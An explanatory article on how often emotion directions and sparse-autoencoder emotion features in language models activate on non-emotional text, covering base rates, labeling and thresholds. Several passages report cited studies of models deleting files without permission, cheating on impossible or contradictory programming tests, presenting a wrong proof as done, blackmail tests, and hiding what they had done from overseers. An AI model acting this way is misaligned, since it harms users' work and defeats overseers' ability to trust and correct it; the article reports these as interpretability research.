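# How often emotion directions in language models activate on non-emotional text

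## Emotion directions, emotion features and the error of reading them backwards

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It represents the text as long lists of numbers, and interpretability is the study of what those numbers stand for. Researchers have found patterns in the numbers that go with emotions. For example, one pattern grows stronger when the model processes a story about a frightened person, and another when the person is proud. Researchers then run other texts through the model, measure the strength of the "afraid" pattern, and take a high value as a sign that fear plays some part in what the model is processing.

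High values also occur on text with no emotion in it. Hollowell measured 171 such patterns in Google's Gemma 2 27B and found a combustion engine patent among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised" (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, 2026). Anyone who relies on these readings needs to know how often this happens, on what kinds of text and at what strengths. The answers do not depend on whether a model feels anything.

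### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (4,608 in Gemma 2 27B), and then updates that vector in a series of steps, the layers (46 in the same model). The vector that travels up through the layers is the residual stream. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, write the update in layer $l$ as

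$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_l))$$

where $x_l$ is the vector that enters the layer and Norm rescales it. MHA, or multi-head attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token by itself. Both add their output to the vector, so information can stay in the stream for many layers. An "activation", from here on, is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer.

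Because of attention, the activation at a word depends on the words before it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic show this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using a pair of prompts for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt the speaker's marriage has been "hard" lately, and in the other it has been "good". Both then describe the same anniversary party in the same words. In the late layers, the "happy" reading continued to differ between the prompts across the shared words. So a high reading on a neutral word is not necessarily a mistake, because the emotion may come from an earlier sentence.

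### How to build an emotion direction

An emotion direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, and the usual way to get one is to compare averages. The recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues has become the reference point for later work, and it goes like this:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbor who wants to install a fence.
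2. For every pairing of an emotion with a topic, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
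4. They averaged these story vectors over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions.

In symbols, if $\bar{x}_s$ is the average activation in story $s$, and $S_e$ is the set of 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, then

$$\mu_e = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s \in S_e} \bar{x}_s, \qquad v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

The vector $v_e$ is the emotion direction. To take a reading on new text, a researcher computes the projection, the dot product of the activation $x$ at some token with the direction scaled to unit length:

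$$r_e(x) = \frac{x \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

Most of the published results for Claude come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They use emotion directions from which Sofroniew and colleagues had also removed the main components of the model's activity on neutral dialogues.

Every emotion gets the same 100 topics, so topic vocabulary, such as words about eviction notices or fences, largely cancels in the subtraction. The labels also seem sound. Hollowell regenerated the story corpus with the same prompt and writing model, read 300 of the stories, and judged that 298 clearly depicted their assigned emotion and that none used a banned word. No second reader checked these judgments.

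The subtraction cannot remove anything that varies with the emotion. The ban covers "afraid" and its synonyms, but the writer can still use threats, dark houses and racing hearts. If stories about fear contain more of these than stories about pride do, the "afraid" direction will contain them too. The original study acknowledges this general limitation in a passage that Hollowell quotes, which says it is not certain that the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend".

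The second gap, which matters more for neutral text, is that the formula has no term for text without emotion. The "afraid" direction contrasts frightened fictional characters with the average emotional one, and how it responds to non-emotional text such as a tax form is an open question. Since each direction is one emotion's mean minus the mean of all the means, the 171 vectors sum to zero, and so do their dot products with any activation. This means that on any token of any text, at least one dot product must be positive unless all 171 are exactly zero. (Scaling a vector to unit length changes the size of its dot products but not their sign, and removing the same neutral components from every vector keeps the sum at zero.) Finding a positive dot product for at least one emotion is therefore uninformative without a threshold.

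Other methods share this property. Wang and colleagues started from 480 short event descriptions, instructed Llama 3.2 3B to respond to each with one of six emotions, and took the activation at the last token of the input. Within each group of six, they subtracted the mean across the emotions, which they treat as a neutral baseline. They defend that assumption with a steering test. When they added the resulting directions to the model's activations, the model expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions can cause emotional output, but the test doesn't measure how they activate on text where nobody asked for an emotion.

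### Emotion features from sparse autoencoders

The other common instrument comes from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on an earlier Claude model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. They call the units features, and the reconstruction has the form

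$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the vector that the feature contributes. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activation, and the activation penalty and the ReLU together hold most features at exactly zero most of the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token in each of the three SAEs, so even in the smallest dictionary the average feature is active on less than 0.03% of tokens.

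The main practical difference is that an emotion direction gives some reading on every token, with no special meaning at zero, while an emotion feature is inactive on nearly all text. Any activation of a feature therefore carries some information. Zero is a natural threshold to start with for features, though researchers can set a higher one and often should.

Emotion directions and emotion features also get their names differently. A direction is named in advance, from the label on the stories. A feature emerges from training without a name and becomes an "emotion feature" when somebody decides that it stands for an emotion, so much depends on how they decide. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, chose up to ten words for each of 26 emotion categories and collected every feature that any of the words activated. In Gemma 2 9B this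 gave 8,249 features for English, from a dictionary of about 16,000. Half of a model's dictionary is unlikely to be about emotion, so many of these features presumably respond to something that emotion words share with other words. This did little harm to the study's purpose, which was to map a complete space of emotions, and Wu, Wang and colleagues say they accepted some redundancy for the sake of coverage. But activity in one of the 8,249 features should not be taken as a sign of emotion.

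Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used a stricter procedure in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, a study of Gemma and Llama models. They kept the features with the strongest average activation on texts of one emotion, set each to zero to see whether the model's answer about the emotion changed, and then selected features whose effect was concentrated on particular emotions. Some features still affected more than one emotion, most often disgust and anger. All 9,870 texts in their dataset carry one of six emotion labels, so the procedure compares emotions with each other but does not test whether a "fear" feature stays inactive on text with no emotion.

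### False positive rate, sensitivity and precision

Suppose someone sets a threshold for the "afraid" reading, and a careful reader labels each passage in a set by whether it expresses fear. Each passage then falls into one of four cells.

| | Passage expresses fear | Passage does not express fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading above the threshold** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Reading at or below it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

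The false positives are the off-target activations. Three rates summarize the table:

- **Sensitivity** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of fearful passages that the instrument catches.
- **False positive rate** is FP / (FP + TN), the share of passages without fear on which it goes off anyway.
- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each use only one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how many passages of each kind there are.

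The word "specificity" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics it is the true negative rate, TN / (TN + FP), or one minus the false positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines it as the proportion of people without a condition whom a test correctly clears, and calls precision by its medical name, positive predictive value. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the claim that when a feature is active, the concept is reliably present in the context, which is precision. Many interpretability papers do the same. An instrument with a false positive rate of 5% has a statistical specificity of 95%, but its precision may be only 25%, as the example further down shows.

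### Reverse inference

Most of the evidence for emotion directions comes from text already known to involve the emotion. For example, researchers show that the "afraid" projection rises on text about fear. People who use the direction want to infer the reverse, that fear must be present when the projection rises.

Brain imaging had this problem first. An ordinary imaging experiment supports the claim that if a person engages cognitive process X, then brain area Z is active. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack observed that the discussion sections of imaging papers were full of the opposite inference, from activity in Z to the engagement of X. He named this reverse inference and quantified the problem. The inference is deductively invalid because Z may be active for other reasons, so it commits the fallacy of affirming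 the consequent. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of anxiety. A study may find a pattern of brain activity in people who report anxiety, but a later observer can infer anxiety from that pattern only if other mental states do not also produce it.

The writer Martin Lindstrom argued in *The New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones, based on activity in a brain region called the insular cortex. In October 2011, Poldrack replied with a letter that 44 other neuroscientists signed. They wrote that insular activity could reflect any of several psychological processes, and that in studies of decision making it accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

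Poldrack did not conclude that reverse inference is worthless. He treated it as a matter of probability, and the tool for that is Bayes' rule. In the terms of emotion readings, let $E$ mean that a passage expresses the emotion and $A$ that the reading is above the threshold. Then

$$P(E \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(A \mid E)\,P(E) + P(A \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)}$$

The left side is precision. On the right, $P(A \mid E)$ is sensitivity, $P(A \mid \neg E)$ is the false positive rate, and $P(E)$ is the base rate, the share of all passages that express the emotion. Showing that fear stories raise the "afraid" reading establishes sensitivity, but not the false positive rate or the base rate.

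Poldrack tested a textbook reverse inference, that activity in Broca's area means a person is processing language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Of the 869 that concerned language, 166 showed activity in the region (19%), compared with 199 of the 2,353 others (8%). If someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that language is involved, seeing the activation should raise it to 0.69. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, the Bayes factor, which by convention counts as weak evidence, even though the association between language and activity in Broca's area is well established.

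People who study language models have a large advantage over Poldrack, who had to estimate selectivity from other laboratories' published experiments, sorted into coarse categories. If they have access to a model's activations, they can run the model on as much non-emotional text as they like and count how often an emotion direction activates.

### Why rare emotions make for poor precision

In an invented example, 2% of a corpus of 10,000 passages express fear, and an "afraid" direction has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The direction activates on 160 of the 200 fearful passages and on 490 of the 9,800 others. About 75% of its 650 activations are therefore on text without fear, which makes its precision about 25%.

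The Bayes factor here is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Anything above 10 counts as strong evidence under the convention by which Broca's area was weak evidence. But the prior odds of fear were 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 16 raises them only to about 1 to 3.

Even if the direction activated on all 200 fearful passages, precision would rise only to 29%. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. At a rate of 1%, false positives drop from 490 to 98 and precision rises to 62%. Reaching 90% precision would take a false positive rate of about 0.18%, or about 18 errors in 9,800 passages. The table gives precision for other cases, all at a sensitivity of 80%.

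| Share of passages that express fear | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% | 80% |

The first row roughly matches a validation set that is half fear and half something else, and the lower rows are closer to ordinary documents. The same direction with the same threshold can have a precision of 94% on the validation set and 7% on ordinary documents. This effect has long been known in medical testing. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative). Its positive results are right 82% of the time when half the population has the disease, and 19% of the time when one person in twenty does.

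A precision figure is therefore of little use without the base rate, and one measured on test stories cannot be applied to a web corpus. The false positive rate transfers better because it does not depend on the base rate, but it transfers only between similar kinds of text. A rate measured on recipes may be far too low for accident reports. A factual accident report contains no more fear than a recipe does, but it describes far more of the dangers that frightened characters in stories tend to face.

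## Deciding which text counts as non-emotional

An accident report in which nobody expresses fear is non-emotional text if the test is expressed emotion, but not if the test is whether the text describes something frightening. The two tests therefore give different false positive rates for the same direction, threshold and corpus. Researchers have to choose between them before counting, and they need finer labels than "emotional" and "neutral" to do so.

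### Five kinds of text

Five labels cover most of the cases that cause trouble. The table applies them to fear, with invented examples.

| Label | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressed** | Somebody feels the emotion, whether or not the passage names it | "She checked the lock a third time, and her hands would not stop shaking." |
| **Word only** | A word for the emotion, but nobody who feels it | "I'm afraid the shop closes at six." |
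| **Evocative** | A situation that would cause the emotion in most people, with no sign of what anyone feels | "The brakes failed on the hill with two children in the back seat." |
| **Threat only** | Danger or urgency that affects nobody | "Pressure in the unmanned test tank is above the limit and rising." |
| **Neutral** | None of the above | "The library opens at nine on weekdays." |

To see how much the labels matter, take an invented corpus of 1,000 passages and an "afraid" direction with a fixed threshold.

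| Label | Passages | Readings above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 40 | 32 |
| Word only | 20 | 5 |
| Evocative | 60 | 30 |
| Threat only | 80 | 16 |
| Neutral | 800 | 8 |

The direction activates on 91 passages. How many of these are errors depends on what a high reading is supposed to mean.

| Claim about a high reading | Labels that make it correct | False positive rate | Precision | Sensitivity |
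|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody feels fear | Expressed | 6.1% | 35% | 80% |
| Somebody feels fear, or most people would | Expressed, evocative | 3.2% | 68% | 62% |
| There is danger | Expressed, evocative, threat only | 1.6% | 86% | 43% |

The false positive rate falls by about three quarters from the first row to the last, though the readings are the same. Sensitivity also falls, because the direction misses half of the evocative passages and most of the threat-only ones. Someone who widens the claim after seeing the results can make the false positive rate look much better, and readers won't see the drop in sensitivity unless it is reported too.

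Researchers draw these lines in different places. When Hollowell checked 300 generated stories, one of the two failures was a story in which the situation implied exasperation but the character never showed it. Hollowell therefore counted an evocative passage as not depicting the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues were stricter about what counts as neutral. Their prompt for neutral dialogues ruled out all emotion, including implied emotion, and even pleasantries such as "Great question!" Low readings on such dialogues would suggest that the directions rarely activate on neutral text, but would not test the word-only, evocative and threat-only cases.

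Whether a feature appears to be exclusive to emotional text also depends on which neutral texts it is tested on. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports 310 sparse autoencoder features that activate exclusively on emotional text, defined as activation above 5 on emotional passages and below 1 on neutral ones. It also notes that a passage about grief activates features for memory and physical heaviness. A memory feature would pass this test if the neutral texts were about cooking or the weather, but would fail if they included one about memory.

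A passage also needs a separate label for each emotion. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tests whether models can recognize hidden emotions. One test item is a dialogue between Mary and her husband, who has secretly deleted his chats with an ex-girlfriend. Mary ends by remarking that the two of them are "chatting so happily", and the answer key labels her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger. The passage counts as non-emotional for a "happy" direction, since it contains the word "happily" without expressing happiness, but it counts as emotional for an "angry" direction.

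If a study has the resources, it is useful to add a sixth label for text that describes a situation that would normally cause the feeling but explicitly states that nobody has it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used such sentences to study representations of pain in 25 models. They built a pain direction by contrasting sentences about pain with controls, which included threats without harm, bad news about the world, and neutral statements. They then tested it on "numb" sentences, which describe an injury and state that the person feels no pain. On a standardized scale, pain sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9 and numb sentences about −0.4 to +0.3, so the direction mostly tracks pain rather than injury. But in every model the numb sentences scored above all the other controls, which suggests that describing an injury raises the score somewhat even when the person feels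 no pain.

### Setbacks in the middle of a task

The hardest passages to label come from transcripts of models doing tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion directions over transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined the ones with the highest readings. In one, a user asks Claude to find the payment term in an attached contract but attaches nothing. The "surprised" reading is minimal on the request, then rises sharply in Claude's reasoning and peaks on phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". The researchers suggest that this direction may respond broadly to violated assumptions.

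In a programming session, Claude has used much of its token budget with the work unfinished, and remarks that it is at 501,000 tokens and needs to be efficient. The "desperate" reading rises on this remark and the "happy" reading falls. The "panicked" reading rises when an interface is stuck or broken, or when data seem contradictory, such as when Claude counts 21 customers in a document that gives the total as 20. It also rises when a search for a username finds nobody and Claude writes "Oh no!"

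"Oh no!" is easy to label because it expresses alarm regardless of who or what wrote it. The remark about tokens is harder. If Claude counts as a character in the transcript, the remark is evocative, because a person running out of budget halfway through a job might well feel desperate. Otherwise, nobody is affected and the remark is threat only. Labelers can settle this with a written rule on whether the AI assistant counts as a character. They don't need to decide whether Claude feels anything, just as readers can tell that the training stories express fear even though the frightened characters in them don't feel anything.

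Setbacks often come with emotional language, so it is hard to tell which of the two raised the reading. Anthropic reports an example in its 2026 system card (a long report on a model's testing) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. A command-line tool that the model needed returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to use it. The "desperate" reading rose gradually over these attempts, but the model was also writing code comments such as "# This is getting desperate".

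These cases don't show how often setbacks raise the readings, because the researchers found them by looking at the top of a ranking. Sofroniew and colleagues say that most of the high activations in the transcripts from Claude's training fell on text that expressed emotion as part of the task, such as roleplay, or on material in the prompt, such as an account of a distressing situation. They selected the broken interface and similar cases because they found them more interesting.

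### Emotion from earlier and later text

Labelers need context to judge even a plain sentence, because the emotion readings on it can depend on earlier text. In the early layers, the "happy" readings for the anniversary-party prompts differ most at the word "hard" or "good", which describes the marriage, and hardly at all in the shared sentence about the party. In the late layers, the difference carries over into that sentence, where it peaks at "throwing" and then persists at a low level. It is very pronounced again at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply.

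A labeler who sees only the sentence about the party has to give both copies the same label, so the difference between the readings will look like noise. To avoid this, labelers should see everything the model had processed up to that point. This is only one pair of prompts, and the carried-over difference is small, so it may rarely push a reading across a threshold. Measuring how often it does requires labels that take the context into account.

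Context can also lower a reading. When a user writes that they are not feeling an emotion, the reading at the emotion word is about as high in the early layers as it would be without the "not", but it drops to near zero by the late layers. Passages that deny an emotion would therefore cause more false positives at an early layer than at a late one.

The text after a passage also matters. The colon before Claude's reply has no emotional content, but across eight prompts the readings there correlated at 0.87 with the readings on the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for the punctuation mark that ends the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues take this to mean that Claude is preparing the emotional tone of its answer. If they are right, a high reading at the colon is correct when an emotional reply follows, so labelers should see a few sentences beyond the passage and note where the emotion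 occurs. Ready-made datasets are unlikely to help, because most sentiment analysis datasets leave out the context in which an opinion was expressed, as Shvets (2025) observes in *Emo Pillars*.

### A broad concept or a projection of the situation

Even if the labelers have the full context and agree that Claude's remark about its token budget is evocative, whether the "desperate" reading is an error depends on what the direction represents, and there are two accounts of that.

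Sofroniew and colleagues found that their directions activate on overt expressions of emotion, on references to someone known to feel the emotion, and on situations likely to provoke it in the character the model is playing. They conclude that each direction encodes the broad concept of an emotion. If they are right, the "desperate" reading on the token budget and the "surprised" reading on the missing contract are on-target, while high readings on a combustion engine patent are still off-target. But their account is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which situations count, because almost anything that goes wrong would provoke some emotion in somebody.

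Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers a different account. A model may represent situations in terms of how severe the constraints are, how likely monitoring is, or whether the consequences can be reversed. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a direction built from stories about desperate characters will pick up "narrowing options" whether or not the model has a separate representation of desperation. In symbols, let $E$ be the space spanned by all the emotion directions. Any activation then splits into two parts,

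$$x = x_E + x_\perp, \qquad x_\perp \cdot v_e = 0 \ \text{ for every emotion } e$$

and emotion readings depend only on $x_E$. Peiris's hypothesis is that $x_E$ is the projection of a richer representation of the situation, and that much of this representation may lie in $x_\perp$, where no emotion direction can detect it.

The training stories give this hypothesis some support. In one published "desperate" story, a person finds a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop. The topic doesn't require money trouble, but the story adds a bounced rent check and a disconnected phone, and describes the pawn shop as the character's "last option". These details were added along with the emotion, so the subtraction doesn't remove them.

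*When emotion descriptors fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about fear readings. These readings rise when a cheerful user reports a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and the essay suggests this may be a form of risk assessment.

Most of Peiris's evidence comes from the Mythos Preview system card. In one experiment, Anthropic took coding sessions that had ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and re-ran the last step with various directions added to the activations. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more common. Directions for frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did directions for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is not, and argues that their shared effect makes sense if both put the model into a careful, risk-aware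 context. The effect also makes sense on the other account, since a frightened person and a meticulous one may both check before they act. Anthropic interprets the results as negative emotions pushing the model to stop and think.

A second piece of evidence is a transcript in which the model tries to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" reading rises as the attempts fail, drops when the model settles for a trivial version of the problem, and jumps when the model doubts that this will work. At the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rise as the model presents its proof, which is wrong. Peiris argues that these positive readings would be anomalous if the directions tracked emotions, because the model has achieved nothing. This argument is weak, because people who wrongly believe they have solved a problem are satisfied too.

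Peiris also cites the original study's finding that adding the "desperate" direction made Claude cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, while its writing stayed composed. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, the writing should look desperate. Defenders of the emotion account can reply that people do desperate things calmly, and that a representation can affect what a model does without affecting its tone.

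The best argument for Peiris's account is that it covers two results that seem inconsistent. Negative emotions make destructive actions less likely, but desperation makes cheating more likely, and Peiris can explain both by saying that the model does whatever suits its situation. Defenders of the emotion account can answer that desperation and paranoia are different emotions with different effects. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction made blackmail less likely in another test, so a direction's effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Peiris objects that the emotion account becomes difficult to falsify if every emotion may have its own effect. That objection is fair, but Peiris's own explanation is about as difficult to falsify.

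Peiris proposes taking emotion readings on the episodes in the system card where the model hid what it had done, which would need little new work. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, such as one for avoiding suspicion, but did not report emotion readings. If the emotion readings are flat while the concealment features are strongly active, something that matters for behavior lies outside the space of emotions. Peiris also suggests checking whether features related to cheating activate before the "desperate" reading rises.

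The test would show what emotion readings miss, but not whether the "desperate" reading on a token budget is an error, because both accounts allow a model to represent many things besides emotions. Deciding whether "desperate" is the right label requires an experiment that holds the situation fixed and varies the feeling, as the numb sentences do for pain. One passage could describe a calm person with an hour left and no options, and another a frantic person in the same position. If the "desperate" reading is equally high on both, the direction responds to the situation rather than the feeling.

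### A direction for tasks that go badly

No published result settles the dispute, but Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how much a situation overlaps with a set of emotions. They had three models write stories in which one of 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning an old piano, goes well or badly. The instructions banned emotional words and any statement of how the task was going. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gives a "task going badly" direction. Activation along this direction increases with the number of failed attempts reported in a prompt, up to about ten, but not with the reported running time.

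In Qwen3.6-27B, the direction from stories about successful tasks to stories about failing ones lies partly inside the space spanned by 53 emotion directions. That part accounts for 34% of the direction's squared length, compared with about 1% for a random direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions. It is most similar to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated". Stories about failing tasks therefore tend to score higher on "desperate" than stories about successful ones, even without emotional words. A study that labels such evocative text as non-emotional should expect a higher false positive rate.

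Both parts also affect behavior. On a programming task with contradictory tests that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the outside part reduced this to 70%, and subtracting the inside part at the same strength reduced it to 33%. As Peiris expected, a representation of the situation extends well beyond the emotion directions and influences what the model does. But the inside part, which the emotion directions can read, had the stronger effect, and this favors the other side. The split cannot show whether the inside part is emotional, because the emotion directions that define it may also contain information about situations.

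### Fix the claim, then the labels

Researchers can measure an error rate without resolving this dispute if they first write down what they claim a high reading means. If the claim is that the text expresses desperation, only high readings on expressed passages count as correct. High readings on evocative passages also count if the claim is that the situation would make most people desperate. The labels follow from the claim, and labelers should assign them before anyone looks at the readings. Reporting the share of activations for each of the five labels also lets readers who prefer a different claim work out the rate.

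At least two people should label the same passages independently, and the study should report how well they agree. This is not yet common practice. Hollowell had no second reader, and notes that Sofroniew and colleagues describe their own check as "manual inspection" without giving the number of coders or their agreement. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

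where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when emotion is rare. Suppose that two labelers each mark 50 of 1,000 passages as fearful, but only 20 of these are the same passages. They agree on 94% of the corpus. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37.

A language model can do some of the labeling, but its labels need the same check against human labels. Shvets reports that models such as GPT-4 over-predict emotions. Over-predicting would move borderline passages out of the non-emotional set. These passages are probably the ones most likely to activate an emotion direction, so the measured false positive rate would be too low.

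Labeling emotional passages as non-emotional makes the measured false positive rate too high. If 1% of the passages labeled non-fearful do express fear, a direction with 80% sensitivity will show a false positive rate of about 0.8% even if it never activates wrongly. That is more than four times the 0.18% that an "afraid" direction needed for 90% precision when 2% of passages expressed fear. To measure a rate that low, researchers have to reread the passages on which the direction activated, mixed with others on which it didn't so that the labelers can't tell which are which.

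## Setting the threshold and the unit of text

An emotion direction gives a reading on every token, so measuring how often it activates requires a threshold. Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate their directions with passages in which they highlight the tokens above the 90th percentile on a large dataset. Hollowell's version of the figure uses each direction's own 90th percentile. If that percentile is computed on the corpus being measured, 10% of the tokens lie above it by construction, whether or not the text is emotional. In Hollowell's corpus of 25.1 million tokens, that is 2.5 million tokens for each of the 171 emotions, and the average token is above the threshold for 17 of them.

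Percentiles are useful in a figure for showing which parts of a passage have the highest readings. But a 90th-percentile threshold selects the top 10% of tokens by definition, so the 10% is not a finding about the direction. Percentiles work even less well for sparse autoencoder features. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, its 90th percentile is zero, so every token on which it is active is above the threshold.

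The original study colors each transcript on its own scale, where 1 is the 99th percentile of the readings' magnitudes across the emotion directions on that transcript. A transcript with weak readings therefore gets about as much deep color as one with strong readings, so readers can't compare colors between transcripts.

### Raw projections and cosine similarity

The projection is the length of the activation times the cosine of its angle to the direction:

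$$r_e(x) = \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta_e$$

Activation lengths differ greatly between layers. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average length of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 (the source of most of the emotion readings) and 42,900 at the last layer. To reach a raw threshold of 1,000, an activation of average length needs a cosine of about 0.05 at layer 31 and 0.30 at layer 12, and at layer 0 it can't reach the threshold at any angle. A raw threshold therefore works for only one layer of one model, and even there it favors tokens with long activations.

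Cosine similarity divides out the length of each activation, so researchers have to save those lengths during the sweep. Hollowell saved only the projections, so computing exact cosines for the 25.1 million tokens would require running the model again.

Cosine similarity also includes whatever all texts have in common. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* gives an extreme example, where the raw cosine similarity between the feature activations of different contexts was always above 0.999. A method that subtracted each feature's average on a reference corpus and kept only whether the result was positive got 19 of 20 matches right. The study compared texts with each other rather than with an emotion direction, but a shared baseline also distorts emotion readings.

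### Offsets between emotions

Let $m$ be the average activation on some reference corpus, and $u_e$ the direction for emotion $e$ scaled to unit length. Any projection then splits into two terms:

$$r_e(x) = m \cdot u_e + (x - m) \cdot u_e$$

The first term, the direction's offset, is the same for every text. It can be large enough to hide the second term, which depends on the text. In an invented example, "sad" has an offset of 300 and "afraid" an offset of −100. A frightening passage raises "afraid" by 150 and "sad" by 20. The readings are 50 for "afraid" and 320 for "sad", so "sad" has the higher reading on a passage about fear, and probably on most other passages.

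Hollowell ran into this problem with 12 short prompts from the original study. Each evokes one emotion without naming it. The prompt for "afraid", for example, describes a break-in while the user's phone is dying. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude and found high cosine similarities between the prompts and the intended emotions. Hollowell used raw projections in Gemma 2 27B, and the intended emotion didn't have the highest reading for any of the 12 prompts. The directions turned out to have large offsets. Hollowell then centered each direction's readings by subtracting their mean across the prompts, and the intended emotion was in the top 15 for all 12.

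Hollowell chose this scoring rule after the strict test had failed, and calls the result "a diagnostic clue rather than a finding". That label is right, because the rule is more lenient: it centers the readings and accepts any rank in the top 15 instead of only first place. Without a top-15 count for the raw projections, we cannot tell how much of the change from 0 to 12 came from the centering. The result is still far above chance, since random rankings of 171 emotions would put about one of the 12 in the top 15.

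Another weakness is that the means come from the same 12 prompts, each evoking a different emotion, so "afraid" counts as high on the break-in if it is higher there than on the other eleven. Someone with a single new document has no such set for comparison and must estimate the offsets from separate text. Hollowell also took the readings at the last token of the user's message, where readings in Claude had predicted the emotion of the reply less well than readings at the colon just before the reply.

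Cleaning the directions against neutral dialogues may not remove the offsets. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the components along which the neutral activations vary most around their mean. Removing those components from a direction can leave its projection on the mean unchanged.

An offset can also be mistaken for a finding. Sofroniew and colleagues observed that all 12 prompts activated the "loving" direction at the colon before Claude's reply, and interpreted this as consistent with a tendency toward empathetic replies. In a separate set of eight prompts, the "loving" reading rose between the end of the user's message and the colon. An offset that is equal at all tokens can't explain this rise, but an offset specific to the colon could. Measuring the direction at the same colon after requests such as a unit conversion would help to separate the two explanations.

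### Z-scores and thresholds from neutral text

A z-score removes the offset and also puts all the directions on one scale:

$$z_e(x) = \frac{r_e(x) - m_e}{s_e}$$

Here $m_e$ and $s_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the direction's readings on a reference corpus. Sofroniew and colleagues use z-scores in their blackmail experiment, with more than 6,000 transcripts of model evaluations as the reference. A z-score of zero for "desperate" means that the reading equals the average across those transcripts. If many of the evaluations put the model under pressure, that average could be high compared with readings on recipes.

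A z-score threshold doesn't guarantee a particular error rate either. If the readings on neutral text follow a normal curve, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. For other distributions the share can be larger, and Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 15.6%.

It is safer to take the threshold directly from neutral text:

1. Collect a neutral corpus that shares no text with the stories behind the direction, the dialogues used for cleaning it, or the test set.
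2. Take one reading for each unit of text, and find the value that only 1% of the readings exceed.
3. Fix that value, and then run the test set.

The threshold is chosen to give a 1% false positive rate on neutral text. The findings are the sensitivity at that threshold and the false positive rates on harder kinds of non-emotional text, such as accident reports.

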